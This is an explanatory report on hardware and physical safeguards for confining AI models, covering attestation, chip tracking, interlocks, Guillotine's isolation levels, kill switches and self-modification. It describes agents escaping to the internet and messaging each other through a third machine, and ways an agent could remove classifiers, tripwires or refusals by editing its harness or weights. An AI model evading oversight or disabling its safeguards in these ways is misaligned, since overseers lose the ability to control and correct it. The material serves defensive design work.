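Measured boot records the software a machine loads as it starts. A small program that the manufacturer permanently fixed in the chip runs first. Before it hands over to the next piece of software, it computes that software's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the software changes. It adds the hash to a protected register. The next piece does the same for the one after it, and so on up to the operating system.

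Software can change the register only by replacing its current value r with H(r ‖ h), the hash of r joined to the new fingerprint h. The final value therefore depends on every piece of software loaded and on the loading order. A malicious program that loads late can't remove its own fingerprint without restarting the machine, which starts the process again.

Attestation lets a remote verifier check the record. The verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and the register's value with a private key that never leaves the chip. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the value with the one that approved software would produce. Because the random number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old answer.

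A successful check shows only which software loaded, not whether that software has flaws. An attacker who takes over the machine after startup may leave the measurements unchanged. OpenAI's package service could have passed such a check throughout July despite its flaws.

Mickens and colleagues require attestation in Guillotine. Before an administrator's terminal sends a model to a machine, it checks that the machine has genuine Guillotine chips and a valid hypervisor. Once running, the hypervisor shows every computer it contacts a certificate issued by an AI regulator, so that the computer can treat the connection with suspicion. The hypervisor also refuses connections from other Guillotine hypervisors to stop models from improving each other. This rule covers only direct connections, so two models could still leave messages for each other on a third machine, as the agents in OpenAI's July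 test did.

Attestation can also show roughly where a chip is. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can add delay, which makes the chip look further away, but can't make the signal faster. The chip has to sign its answer because otherwise another computer near the server could answer in its place.

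An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner says developers have demonstrated this method on Nvidia's H100 chips and that it can identify the country a chip is in. A circle of 1,500 kilometres around Singapore includes several countries, so identifying the country requires shorter delays or several servers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* instead calls location checks unreliable and ineffective at scale.

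### Confidential computing and tampering

Confidential computing keeps a machine's owner from inspecting a program running on it. The processor runs the program in an enclave, a protected region that the host's operating system and hypervisor can't read. If the program needs a GPU, data travels encrypted between the enclave and the GPU, and the GPU blocks the rest of the host from its protected memory. The owner of the data or weights releases the decryption key only after checking the attestation.

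The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes an early demonstration with the company Mithril Security. One party leases a model to another that it doesn't trust with the weights. The borrower runs the model in an enclave on its own machines, while the lender receives reliable usage reports and keeps an off-switch that the borrower can't remove. The demonstration ran on ordinary Intel processors, which limited its speed, and the institute said specific hardware attacks still needed attention. It named Nvidia's H100 as a chip that already had confidential computing features.

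Confidential computing runs a program inside an enclave that protects it from the computer around it. Confinement has the opposite purpose, which is to protect everything else from the program. A model in an enclave can still send out whatever the network allows. The enclave may even make confinement harder, because the machine's owner can't inspect the model's memory the way Guillotine's hypervisor would.

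Confidential computing is better suited to preventing theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and others, 2024), published by the research institute RAND, sets out five security levels for protecting weights. The levels correspond to attackers ranging from amateurs at level 1 to the most capable states at level 5. According to the summary by Mickens and colleagues, developers at level 2 and above keep weights only on servers, not on personal devices. At levels 4 and 5, they also run inference inside confidential computing environments.

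Mickens and colleagues object that the levels lack detailed technical designs and address stolen weights, not the wider problem of a malicious model. The two problems overlap when a model tries to copy its own weights out, and controls on where weights may go would help against both. The enclave itself would help less, because the model is already running inside it.

All these proofs rely on the chip keeping its private key secret. Researchers with physical access have defeated some trusted execution hardware, so security depends on the packaging around a chip as well as its circuits. Tamper-evident packaging shows that somebody has opened it. Stronger designs erase their secrets when they detect an intrusion.

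The US government standard for cryptographic equipment, FIPS 140-3, has four levels. Level 2 requires that tampering leave evidence, and the higher levels require stronger physical protection. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* reports that the H100 passed at Level 2. Corsec was Nvidia's consultant for the process, but the certificate is public.

Evidence of tampering is useful only if somebody checks for it. Mickens and colleagues want people to inspect Guillotine hardware regularly, looking for new equipment as well as damage to existing equipment. A model might persuade a technician to install an extra machine without touching any of the seals.

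### Hardware-enabled guarantees

In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed putting limits and proofs into a single package, which they called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with its memory and a secure processor. Everything going into or out of the AI chip would pass through the secure processor, which could read, encrypt or block it. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the package would erase its secrets and permanently disable the AI chip, for example by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses.

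The secure processor would enforce whatever rules its software contained. It might cap the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, require a current licence for large computations, or encrypt the weights so that only other approved chips could use them. Such rules mostly concern quantities and permissions, so the processor could enforce many of them without having to detect bad behaviour. They also do little to restrict what a model does within its quota. One proposed rule is closer to a guardrail and would require large training runs to include a standard set of safety evaluations.

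Much of the design reflects the need for rival governments to trust the device. The hardware and software would be open for anyone to audit. The secure processor would send nothing to a regulator without the owner's permission, and the chip could work behind an air gap. New rules would need signatures from k of n authorised parties.

Chips would stop working unless their owners installed an update at regular intervals, perhaps every three months. Owners could always return to a permanent basic version, so that updates could not be used to impose ever stricter rules. This version might limit only how many chips can work together. It would also keep chips running if the parties stopped cooperating. If each update needed signatures from five of seven parties, any three could otherwise shut down every chip by refusing to sign.

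Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but didn't know whether it could be secure enough without making AI chips much worse value for money. They expected development to take several years. A prototype then in development used off-the-shelf parts costing less than $5,000 per unit and wasn't meant to meet all the security requirements.

By 2026, at least one mechanism for enforcing rules on chips, the Princeton throttle, had reached detailed circuit design. Ma and colleagues nevertheless say that such mechanisms remain largely policy proposals, citing recent surveys that reached the same conclusion. Lawmakers concentrated on the simpler matter of where chips are located.

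### Laws and chipmakers' commitments

The main American proposal is the Chip Security Act, a bill against smuggling AI chips to China. The text introduced in Congress in May 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on the chips it covered. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the department would also have a year to study other mechanisms, including tamper prevention and workload verification, and could then require them. Workload verification means checking what a chip is computing, so requiring it would bring the law much closer to a safeguard on AI itself.

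Later drafts gave companies more time and more ways to comply. A July 2025 draft from the House Rules Committee counted periodic audits and company certifications as "chip security mechanisms", alongside location checks based on signal delays. Text that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June gave companies a year to comply instead of 180 days.

Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that owners who expect a periodic inspection can move smuggled chips before the inspector arrives. Rehman claims no legal background, but the point is sound and favours attestation, which a verifier can request at any time.

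In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, recalls Nvidia's representatives telling him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which retells an article in MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for confirmation.

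At the end of November, Nvidia committed to some tracking anyway. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia will require neoclouds (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool, which helps Nvidia verify the identity and location of chips. The tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, and Nvidia also plans physical inspections. The company hasn't said what happens to a customer who refuses.

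The bill would also require chipmakers to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package, which Congress had not yet passed.

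Nvidia opposes remote control of its chips, saying they "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could use them too, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption chip with built-in government access. An AT&T researcher found a major design flaw in it in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever used it.

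This objection is stronger against a throttle than against attestation. An attacker who stole the key for signing throttle commands could slow down a whole country's AI chips. Abusing an attestation system would mostly let the attacker learn or falsify information about the chips. Requiring several parties to sign each throttle command, as flexHEG does for its updates, would reduce the risk but not remove it.

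A chip in an approved country can pass every location check while running a dangerous model with no confinement. Mickens and colleagues propose a "policy hypervisor", regulation that would deal with this by specifying how to build a Guillotine-class system and requiring potentially dangerous models to run on one. They suggest applying this requirement to the models that the EU's AI Act classes as posing systemic risk.

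The AI Act already lets the European Commission request a model's technical documentation and source code, which would provide evidence that developers had written the model's software for Guillotine. Regulators could also connect audit computers to a live system and request attestation of its hardware and hypervisor. They would need to make the remaining checks in person, as inspectors do to verify nuclear weapons treaties, because attestation can't show whether the equipment for cutting a data centre's cables still works.

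## Physical disconnection, interlocks and shutdown

Engineers were building equipment to stop dangerous machines long before anyone needed to stop an AI system, and they have learned from several fatal accidents what makes such equipment dependable. Much of it consists of interlocks, which are devices that make a dangerous action impossible until a safe condition holds. For example, a microwave oven has an interlock that cuts the power whenever the door is open.

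### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) installed 11 Therac-25 computer-controlled radiation therapy machines in the United States and Canada. For tumours near the skin, the machine used magnets to spread a weak beam of electrons over the treatment area. For deeper tumours, it fired a beam with about 100 times the current at a metal target, which produced X-rays. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into place. If the machine fired the strong beam when the target was not in place, the patient would receive a massive overdose.

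The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits that monitored the beam and interlocks that kept the machine from firing in an unsafe arrangement. AECL chose not to duplicate this hardware on the Therac-25 and relied solely on software checks by the controlling computer for safety, as Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015) explains. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, count six known overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which killed some patients and seriously injured others.

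Two of the patients died after treatment in Tyler, Texas, in the spring of 1986. In both cases the operator had typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it to electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and if the operator finished the correction within that time, part of the software did not detect it. The machine then fired the strong beam with no target in place. The screen showed only an unexplained error number. In the first case the operator, who was used to frequent, harmless errors, pressed the key to continue, and the machine fired again.

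The Therac-20 contained the same software error, but its interlocks limited the consequences. A physicist at the University of Chicago noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped on his Therac-20 whenever a new class of students began using it. The students entered data in unusual ways, which triggered the error, and the hardware shut the machine down.

The interlocks had also hidden the error. Years of safe use made the software seem reliable, when the interlocks had been keeping the error from causing harm. Developers could make the same mistake with an AI agent. If an agent in a tight sandbox never does any harm, they may credit its training and relax the sandbox.

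AECL tried to fix the faults one at a time. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, it modified the machines and claimed to have made them at least 100,000 times safer. That December, a modified machine in Yakima, Washington, overdosed another patient, though Leveson and Turner report that nobody acknowledged a malfunction until after later accidents. In January 1987, a different error caused an overdose of a second Yakima patient. A software counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the software skipped a safety check whenever the counter was zero. AECL eventually added independent hardware, including a circuit to shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse.

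Leveson and Turner warn against blaming such accidents only on a coding error, because most also have organisational causes. They add that engineers can build protection against software errors into the software itself. The Therac-25 case is therefore better evidence for independent safeguards than for hardware safeguards as such. Hardware safeguards aren't always independent. In *The Therac-25*, a 30-year retrospective, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

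### Failing to the safe state

A nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown, or trip, doesn't need power. In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, electromagnets hold control rods above the core. The rods absorb neutrons, so dropping them in stops the chain reaction. To trip the reactor, the protection system opens the breakers that supply the magnets, and gravity pulls the rods down within a few seconds. Engineers call this design fail-safe because a power cut or a broken wire to the magnets has the same effect.

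A reactor's protection system often has four sensors for each quantity it measures, and it shuts the reactor down when any two show a dangerous value. A single faulty sensor therefore cannot cause a shutdown or prevent one.

A reactor still needs cooling after an emergency shutdown, because radioactive decay in the fuel initially produces heat equal to about 6% of full power. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the running reactors shut down correctly when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami that followed knocked out the power for cooling, and three cores melted.

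The reactor principle would suit a network cable. A relay could use a continuous current to hold the connection closed against a spring that would otherwise open it. If the power failed, the controller crashed or somebody cut the control wire, the spring would disconnect the model. A relay that needed current to open the connection would leave the model online after any of these faults.

Chemical plants keep protection and ordinary control separate. Typically, one controller keeps the level in a tank within its normal range, and a safety instrumented system with its own sensor, logic unit and valve stops the flow if the level gets dangerously high. A fault in the ordinary controller can therefore let the level rise too high without disabling the protection. The safety system also does so little that engineers can analyse and test it thoroughly, as Anderson wanted for a reference monitor.

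### How often a safeguard may fail

The usual measure of such a system is its probability of failure on demand (PFD), which is the chance that it won't act when a dangerous condition arises. Suppose a safety valve gets stuck at an average rate of λ times a year, and nobody notices until the next test, when staff repair it. If the tests are T years apart, the chance that the valve is stuck rises from zero just after a test to about λT just before the next one. On average, then,

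PFD ≈ λT/2.

IEC 61508, the international standard for safety systems that use electronics, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). The table gives each level's PFD for functions that have to act no more than once a year. For functions that have to act more often, the standard uses the number of dangerous failures per hour. The last column applies the formula to a valve that gets stuck once in 100 years on average.

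| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Longest time between tests |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 20 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 2 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10 weeks |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 week |

A company can't claim SIL 4 just by testing an ordinary valve every week, because the standard also has requirements for redundancy and for how engineers design and check the system. Those requirements deal with design faults, which the formula leaves out. AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 also gave precise-looking probabilities but excluded software errors. The formula also leaves out attackers, who can choose the moment when a safeguard is weakest.

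The PFD covers the whole chain from sensor to valve. The sensor might be a pressure gauge in a chemical plant or a classifier in an AI system. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode missed 17% of overeager actions, while even SIL 1, the lowest level, allows a failure rate of at most 10%. If that classifier triggered a switch that fails once in 1,000 times, the combined failure rate would be about 17.1%, nearly all of it from the classifier. The comparison is rough because Anthropic didn't build the classifier to trigger a shutdown. Designers can use more dependable triggers, such as an attempt to reach an unapproved address, but these cover only part of what a model might do wrong.

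### Triton and the key switch

In 2017, intruders put malicious software, later named Triton, into the controllers of the safety instrumented system at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. This might have let them disable the plant's protection against fires, explosions or toxic leaks.

Each controller had a physical key switch. In one position the controller ran its program and blocked changes, and in another it accepted new programs over the network. Somebody had left the key in the programming position. Nobody was hurt, apparently because the intruders made a mistake. Some controllers detected a fault and shut down part of the plant, as fail-safe design requires. The investigation that followed uncovered the intrusion.

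The intruders would probably have failed to install Triton if the key had been in the right position. But the controller's software read the key's position, and analysts found that Triton, once installed, could keep its access even if somebody turned the key back. The key therefore provided only partly physical confinement. A switch that broke the circuit needed to change the program would have been fully physical, although somebody could still have left it in the wrong position.

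### Guillotine's six isolation levels

Mickens and colleagues base Guillotine's physical safeguards on those used in nuclear power plants, aircraft and other systems where failure can kill. Guillotine always keeps the AI model at one of six isolation levels.

| Level | What happens to the model | Physical work needed to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Standard | It uses its ports under the usual supervision | None |
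| 2. Probation | The administrators restrict its inputs or outputs, or log more of its activity | None |
| 3. Severed | It can't use any ports, but its processors stay on | None |
| 4. Offline | All processors lose power, and machinery disconnects the network and power cables | Reconnect the cables |
| 5. Decapitation | As offline, but machinery damages the cables | Replace the cables |
| 6. Immolation | Fire, flooding, an electromagnetic pulse or similar means destroy the processors and the equipment around them | Rebuild the facility |

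The first three levels rely on the hypervisor to restrict the ports. Physical disconnection begins at level 4. Investigators would often prefer level 3, because the hypervisor can still examine the model's memory, whereas level 4 cuts the power and erases most of it. But if they suspect that the model has taken over the hypervisor, they can't trust level 3 and have to give up that evidence.

The administrators work from a control console, a machine with its own wiring to the hypervisor's processors. The hypervisor can move the model to a stricter level by itself but never to a looser one. If it fails an internal check, for example, it restarts with the system offline. A hypervisor under the model's control could therefore shut the service down but couldn't reconnect a cable. It could still do harm at level 1, where the model already has its ports, by approving every request.

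The console and the hypervisor also exchange heartbeats, regular signals that each is still working. If either side stops receiving them, the system goes offline, so a model that disabled the console would lose its connection. The heartbeat gives less protection against a model that took over the hypervisor without disabling it, because the model could keep sending the signals.

### Seven administrators and one vote

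Changing the isolation level from the console takes a vote among seven administrators. At least five must agree to loosen it, but three are enough to tighten it.

Suppose an adversary, perhaps the model itself, has persuaded, bribed or threatened some of the seven administrators. It needs five of them to free the model. It also needs five to block a restriction, because a restriction takes three votes and only two other administrators would remain. In general, if loosening takes *a* votes out of *n* and tightening takes *b*, the adversary needs *a* administrators to free the model and *n* − *b* + 1 to block a restriction. Raising *a* to six would make the model harder to free, but five compromised administrators could still block any restriction.

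If the adversary corrupts each administrator independently with probability 10%, the chance that it gets five or more is

21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.00018,

or about 0.018%. If four votes were enough in either direction, the adversary would need only four administrators, and the chance would be about 0.27%, 15 times as high.

The rule makes it easier to shut the service down wrongly. Three corrupt administrators can take the model offline, and they can keep it there because the other four can't reach five votes. If each of the seven has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that three or more are corrupt is 2.6%. As written, the rule covers every stricter level, so the same three could also have the data centre flooded. Requiring more votes for levels 5 and 6 would reduce this risk with little downside, since the model is already off at level 4.

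The 0.018% figure depends heavily on the administrators being corrupted independently. They may work for the same company, fear the same manager and read the same messages from the model, so an argument or threat that works on one may work on the others. Suppose there is a 5% chance of some shared pressure, and each administrator has an 80% chance of being corrupted if it occurs and about a 6.3% chance if it doesn't. Each administrator's overall chance of corruption is still 10%, but the chance that five or more are corrupted rises to about 4.3%, some 240 times the original figure. If all seven always made the same choice, that chance would be 10%, and the vote would add no protection.

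A vote also doesn't help when most people would make the same mistake on their own. In Anthropic's experiment with professional testers, about 86% approved a plainly dangerous command. If seven administrators each independently had that chance of approving a dangerous request, at least five would approve it 94% of the time. Administrators deciding whether to free a dangerous model would probably be more careful than testers with nothing at stake. Still, seven administrators from different organisations, with separate evidence and no contact with the model, would provide more security than seven colleagues who share an email list.

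Administrators also have to be available. If each has a 50% chance of answering a call at three in the morning, there is a 23% chance that fewer than three will answer. The hypervisor can tighten isolation without them, but only if it or the detector identifies the problem.

### What shutdown costs and what it misses

False trips can easily outnumber real emergencies. If a detector gives one false alarm a month and a real emergency occurs once in ten years, 120 of the 121 alarms in that time are false. OpenAI's developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, states that the company's monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate activity. After enough false alarms, staff may respond as the operator in Tyler did. In Guillotine, a loose wire that interrupts the heartbeat takes the service offline, and restoring it requires five administrators. If this happened every month, they might start approving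 restarts without looking closely.

A false trip does more harm when people depend on the service. A reactor can stop because other power stations replace its output, but an AI system that manages a hospital's emergency calls may not be safe to switch off. Its operator would need people or a simpler system ready to take over. During a brief false alarm, gradually throttling the system would do less damage than disconnecting it. Frequent trips also tempt managers to bypass the switch.

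Even a fail-safe switch can stick if nobody maintains it. At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey in February 1983, the protection system signaled the reactor to shut down, but both circuit breakers stayed closed. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about 25 seconds later. The same breakers had failed three days earlier, but staff hadn't noticed because an operator had shut the reactor down by hand then too. Investigators blamed poor maintenance. An AI company can test a reversible disconnection every month if it accepts the outages, but it can test the machinery for destroying a facility only in parts or on a model of the building.

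Disconnecting one facility also leaves copies running elsewhere. Companies can turn off individual servers, but powerful AI systems run across many of them. In *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, Scribner (2026) notes that no single switch turns off the whole system. In *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, Stan (2026) adds that a company may not control every data centre its model uses. If a model runs at 20 sites and each site's switch has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, there is about a 2% chance that at least one site stays online. A switch also can't stop people from running weights that someone has already stolen or the developer has published.

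A shutdown can also come too late. During OpenAI's September incident, the alert came about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful message to the outside chatbot, according to Stan, but the run went on for hours. A faster switch could have shortened that incident considerably, but in July it wouldn't have helped until somebody knew there was a reason to use it.

### What laboratories say about automated shutdown

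OpenAI has announced the most about automated shutdown. After the Hugging Face attack, it said it wanted "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", in addition to the 30-minute limit it had set for staff. On 2 September the company told members of Congress that its engineers were developing such systems, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’*.

In November OpenAI introduced a central system for stopping research jobs, which it describes in *Control Room*. Control Room gives each job an identification number when a researcher starts it. Each time the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the number is still authorised. To stop the job, a person or a monitor cancels the authorisation, and the software rejects further requests. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions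 to cope with the volume of requests. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models because its researchers' own programs change too often to host a critical safeguard. The software that runs the models also has fewer routes, so it is easier to ensure that every request is checked. The system fails closed, denying every request if Control Room becomes unavailable. This applies the reactor principle to software, but it also means that a fault in one central service can halt research across the company.

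The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the fail-closed rule applied at first only to research on frontier models, with the rest to follow within days. OpenAI also regularly checks for models running outside the system. Its frontier training had resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, and a second model supervises it and can order a stop through Control Room. If such an order had immediately followed the September alert, the agent would have had contact with the chatbot for less than 13 minutes, compared with about 43 if staff had used the full half hour to decide.

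Control Room stops a model's output but not necessarily the programs an agent has already started. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the research process may keep running after it loses access to the model. In July the agents had their own code running on Hugging Face's servers, and cutting off the agents wouldn't have removed it. CIOL adds that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no count of mistaken interventions. Control Room is also software, so a flaw in the programs that enforce it could defeat it. A relay on the network cable would still work despite such a flaw, but it would stop every job on the cluster, while Control Room can stop just one.

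According to Scribner, Anthropic has focused more on whether its monitors can detect sabotage than on automatic shutdown. In one test, the monitors had ten attempts at catching each of 40 simulated attacks. They never caught 20 of the attacks, and they caught only 8 every time. Anthropic had designed these attacks to be difficult, so the miss rate in ordinary use could be much lower. An automatic shutdown that depends on the monitors won't happen if they miss an attack, so it makes sense to work on detection first. According to The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026), Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said in September that most laboratories have some way to pull the plug and that the law may need to require one.

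American politicians disagree about who should control the switch. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Congressmen Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to slow down or shut down a dangerous system. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave that decision to the companies, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that it is still unclear who would trigger a switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order on 18 September that tells state officials to advance a kill switch for frontier models and, according to Stan, to check regularly that it works.

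## What changes when a model can modify itself

A safety test describes an AI system as it was on the day of the test, and some systems keep changing afterwards even without an outside attacker. As Mickens and colleagues recount, the mathematician I. J. Good introduced the term "intelligence explosion" in 1966 for the gains that might follow once a machine could reason better than people. Researchers have so far built much more limited self-modifying systems, but these have already shown that fairly small changes can undo a safeguard.

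### Four kinds of change

Self-modification means any change an AI system makes to its own weights, instructions, memory, tools or code, or to those of its successor. For the complaints agent, it could take four forms.

- **Changed weights.** The agent trains on its own past cases every night, which alters the numbers inside the model.
- **Changed instructions, memory or tools.** The weights stay the same, but the agent keeps notes on what worked, rewrites its own prompt or installs a new tool.
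- **Changed or newly written code.** The agent edits its harness (the program that turns its text into actions), or writes new programs and runs them.
- **A successor or a copy elsewhere.** The agent helps to train the model that will replace it, or copies its own weights to another machine.

| What changes | Refusal training | External classifier | Software sandbox | Physical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
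| Weights | May weaken or disappear | Keeps running, but nobody has tested it on the new model | Same permissions, but the new model may be better at finding flaws | Unchanged |
| Instructions, memory or tools | Refusals can become rarer even though the weights are the same | Keeps running, but a new tool may avoid it | Holds if new tools run inside it | Unchanged |
| Code | New code can discard a refusal and try again | Disappears if the agent can edit the code that calls it | Holds if the agent can't write to it | Unchanged |
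| Successor or copy elsewhere | A copy keeps it until somebody retrains the copy, but a successor may never have it | Absent unless the new host installs one | Absent unless the new host installs one | Restricts only the original machine |

If the harness sends each action to an external classifier, an agent that can edit the harness can remove that step, but it can't if a gateway on another machine sends them. An update to the model is more likely to break a probe than a separate classifier, because the probe's weights are fitted to one model's activations. After the update, the same harmful request may produce different activations, and the probe may miss the request until someone retrains the probe.

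A physical limit cannot restrain a copy of the model on someone else's computer, so it can only help against such copies by keeping the weights from leaving.

### Why an outside limit survives an update

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses a notation that makes the case for confinement easy to state. θ stands for everything in an agent that can change, namely its model, memory, tools and workflow. After each task, the agent updates itself to θ′ = f(θ, τ, r), where τ is the record of what it did, r is the feedback it received and f is the update method.

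An action can take effect only if the agent attempts it and its environment permits it. Refusal training reduces the set of actions the agent will attempt, so any update to the agent's parameters may undo the training. External limits determine which actions the environment permits, regardless of the agent's parameters, so they still hold after an update. A designer who has made sure that no permitted action would be disastrous doesn't have to predict how the agent will change.

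In the complaints example, E includes reading the customer database and replying to customers but not connecting to an outside address, and retraining the agent cannot add that connection. However, the agent may start to use more of E than it did before. Perhaps the original agent almost never told one customer about another's complaint, although the environment permitted it, and the updated agent does it every day.

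The argument holds only under three conditions.

- **The modified system can't write to the enforcer.** Otherwise E depends on θ after all.
- **Every effect passes through the enforcer.** An effect that takes another route isn't subject to E.
- **The enforcer has no flaw that the modified system can find.** A flaw adds actions to E that the designer never intended.

The conditions about writing and routes correspond to Anderson's requirements that a reference monitor be tamper-proof and always invoked. Many agents don't meet the first. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* points out that an agent with broad access to a computer runs in the same software as its restrictions, and may be able to edit the configuration that contains them. Babcock and colleagues write that an AI with full control of its hardware could remove tripwires, whereas security boundaries inside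 the container could protect the tripwires and hide from the AI which ones exist. They add that disconnecting a laboratory from the internet doesn't protect the monitoring systems or the tests, and doesn't stop an AI from altering the hardware so that part of the AI survives a restart.

Anderson also wanted his monitor to be small enough to verify. If the confined program can't change, a designer might accept a monitor that hasn't been fully verified, as long as its flaws are too hard for that program to find. A program that improves itself may find them later.

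Repetition alone is a problem. If each run has a 0.01% chance of escape and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one escape in 10,000 runs is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If self-improvement doubles the chance per run every 1,000 runs, the cumulative chance reaches 63% after only about 3,000 runs. If defenders instead repair flaws fast enough to halve the chance per run every 1,000 runs, the cumulative chance never exceeds about 13%. The outcome therefore depends on whether repairs keep up with the system's improvement. These rates are only illustrations, since nobody has measured them for a self-improving model.

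It is also doubtful that the risks of separate runs are independent. If the sandbox has no flaw within the system's reach, 10,000 runs are as safe as one, but if it has a flaw that is easy to find, the first few runs may discover it. Without a cable, there is no risk by that route in any run, which is the best reason for physically confining a system that will run many times and change as it goes.

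### Guillotine's lock on executable memory

Guillotine includes a mechanism aimed at self-modification. A computer's memory is divided into small blocks called pages, and a part of the processor called the memory management unit controls whether programs can read, write to or execute each page. Executing a page means running its contents as instructions. Once the model's software has loaded, a hypervisor core sets the model core's memory management unit so that the model cannot write to existing executable pages or create new ones.

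Mickens and colleagues compare this to a protection Apple uses for the core of its operating systems. They expect it to need little extra hardware, because the chip only has to store where the permitted regions begin and end. The hypervisor cores lock their own memory in the same way after loading.

The lock stops the model from adding machine code, the instructions a processor runs directly, so the model can't rewrite the machine code of its own software while that software runs. The lock would also break some legitimate software, such as compilers that generate machine code as a program runs, so developers would have to compile everything in advance.

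Much of today's AI software, however, runs through an interpreter rather than as native code. A Python program is a text file, and the interpreter is a separate program that reads it and carries out its instructions. The processor handles the text file as data. If the approved software includes a Python interpreter, the model can write a new Python program and run it without creating any executable pages. Designers could leave out the interpreter or let it run only signed files, but an agent used for writing software needs to run what it writes.

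A model's behaviour depends even more on its weights, which are also data. Updating them can remove the model's refusals without changing any executable page. Mickens and colleagues recognise that runaway self-improvement could involve weights as well as code, and say in a single clause that model cores shouldn't be able to read, modify or create pages containing weights. However, the mechanism they describe in detail covers only executable pages.

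Locking the weights should be practical, since inference only needs to read them. But during inference, a large model's weights sit mostly in GPU memory, which the model core's memory management unit doesn't control. The hypervisor can inspect every command sent to a GPU and refuse any that would overwrite weights. However, a program already running on the GPU can write to GPU memory without sending another command, so the GPU would need its own way to lock the weights.

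That lock couldn't cover all of the GPU's memory, because the GPU also stores a cache of intermediate results for the text so far, and the model adds to it with every token. The hardware would have to keep the weights read-only and the cache writable.

Protecting the original weights may not be enough. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, leaves them unchanged and adds a small correction. A layer that computed Wx from its input x now computes Wx + B(Ax), and training changes only A and B. If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a typical A and B together might hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. A and B could be stored in ordinary writable memory. To prevent this kind of change, the locked code would have to contain no function for adding such corrections, and the hypervisor would have to stop the model from building one out of ordinary GPU operations.

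A model could still learn from its context even if its code and weights were perfectly locked. Language models tend to follow the pattern of a few examples in their prompt, and the context must stay writable because it holds the user's question and the model's own answer. Erasing the context after each task returns the model to its starting state, as Lampson's ban on memory would require, but an agent working on one task for a week could change considerably before then. Attestation could show that the weights at startup matched the approved ones, but not what the model had since learned from its context.

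### How little training it takes to weaken refusals

Developers routinely fine-tune models, so there is plenty of evidence about how changing a model's weights affects its refusals. Training on harmful examples weakens refusals, and training on harmless ones can weaken them too, as Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in a 2023 paper, *Fine-tuning aligned language models compromises safety, even when users do not intend to!* *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes later work by He and colleagues, who selected harmless examples whose representations inside the model were similar to those of harmful data. Fine-tuning on them made the model less safe.

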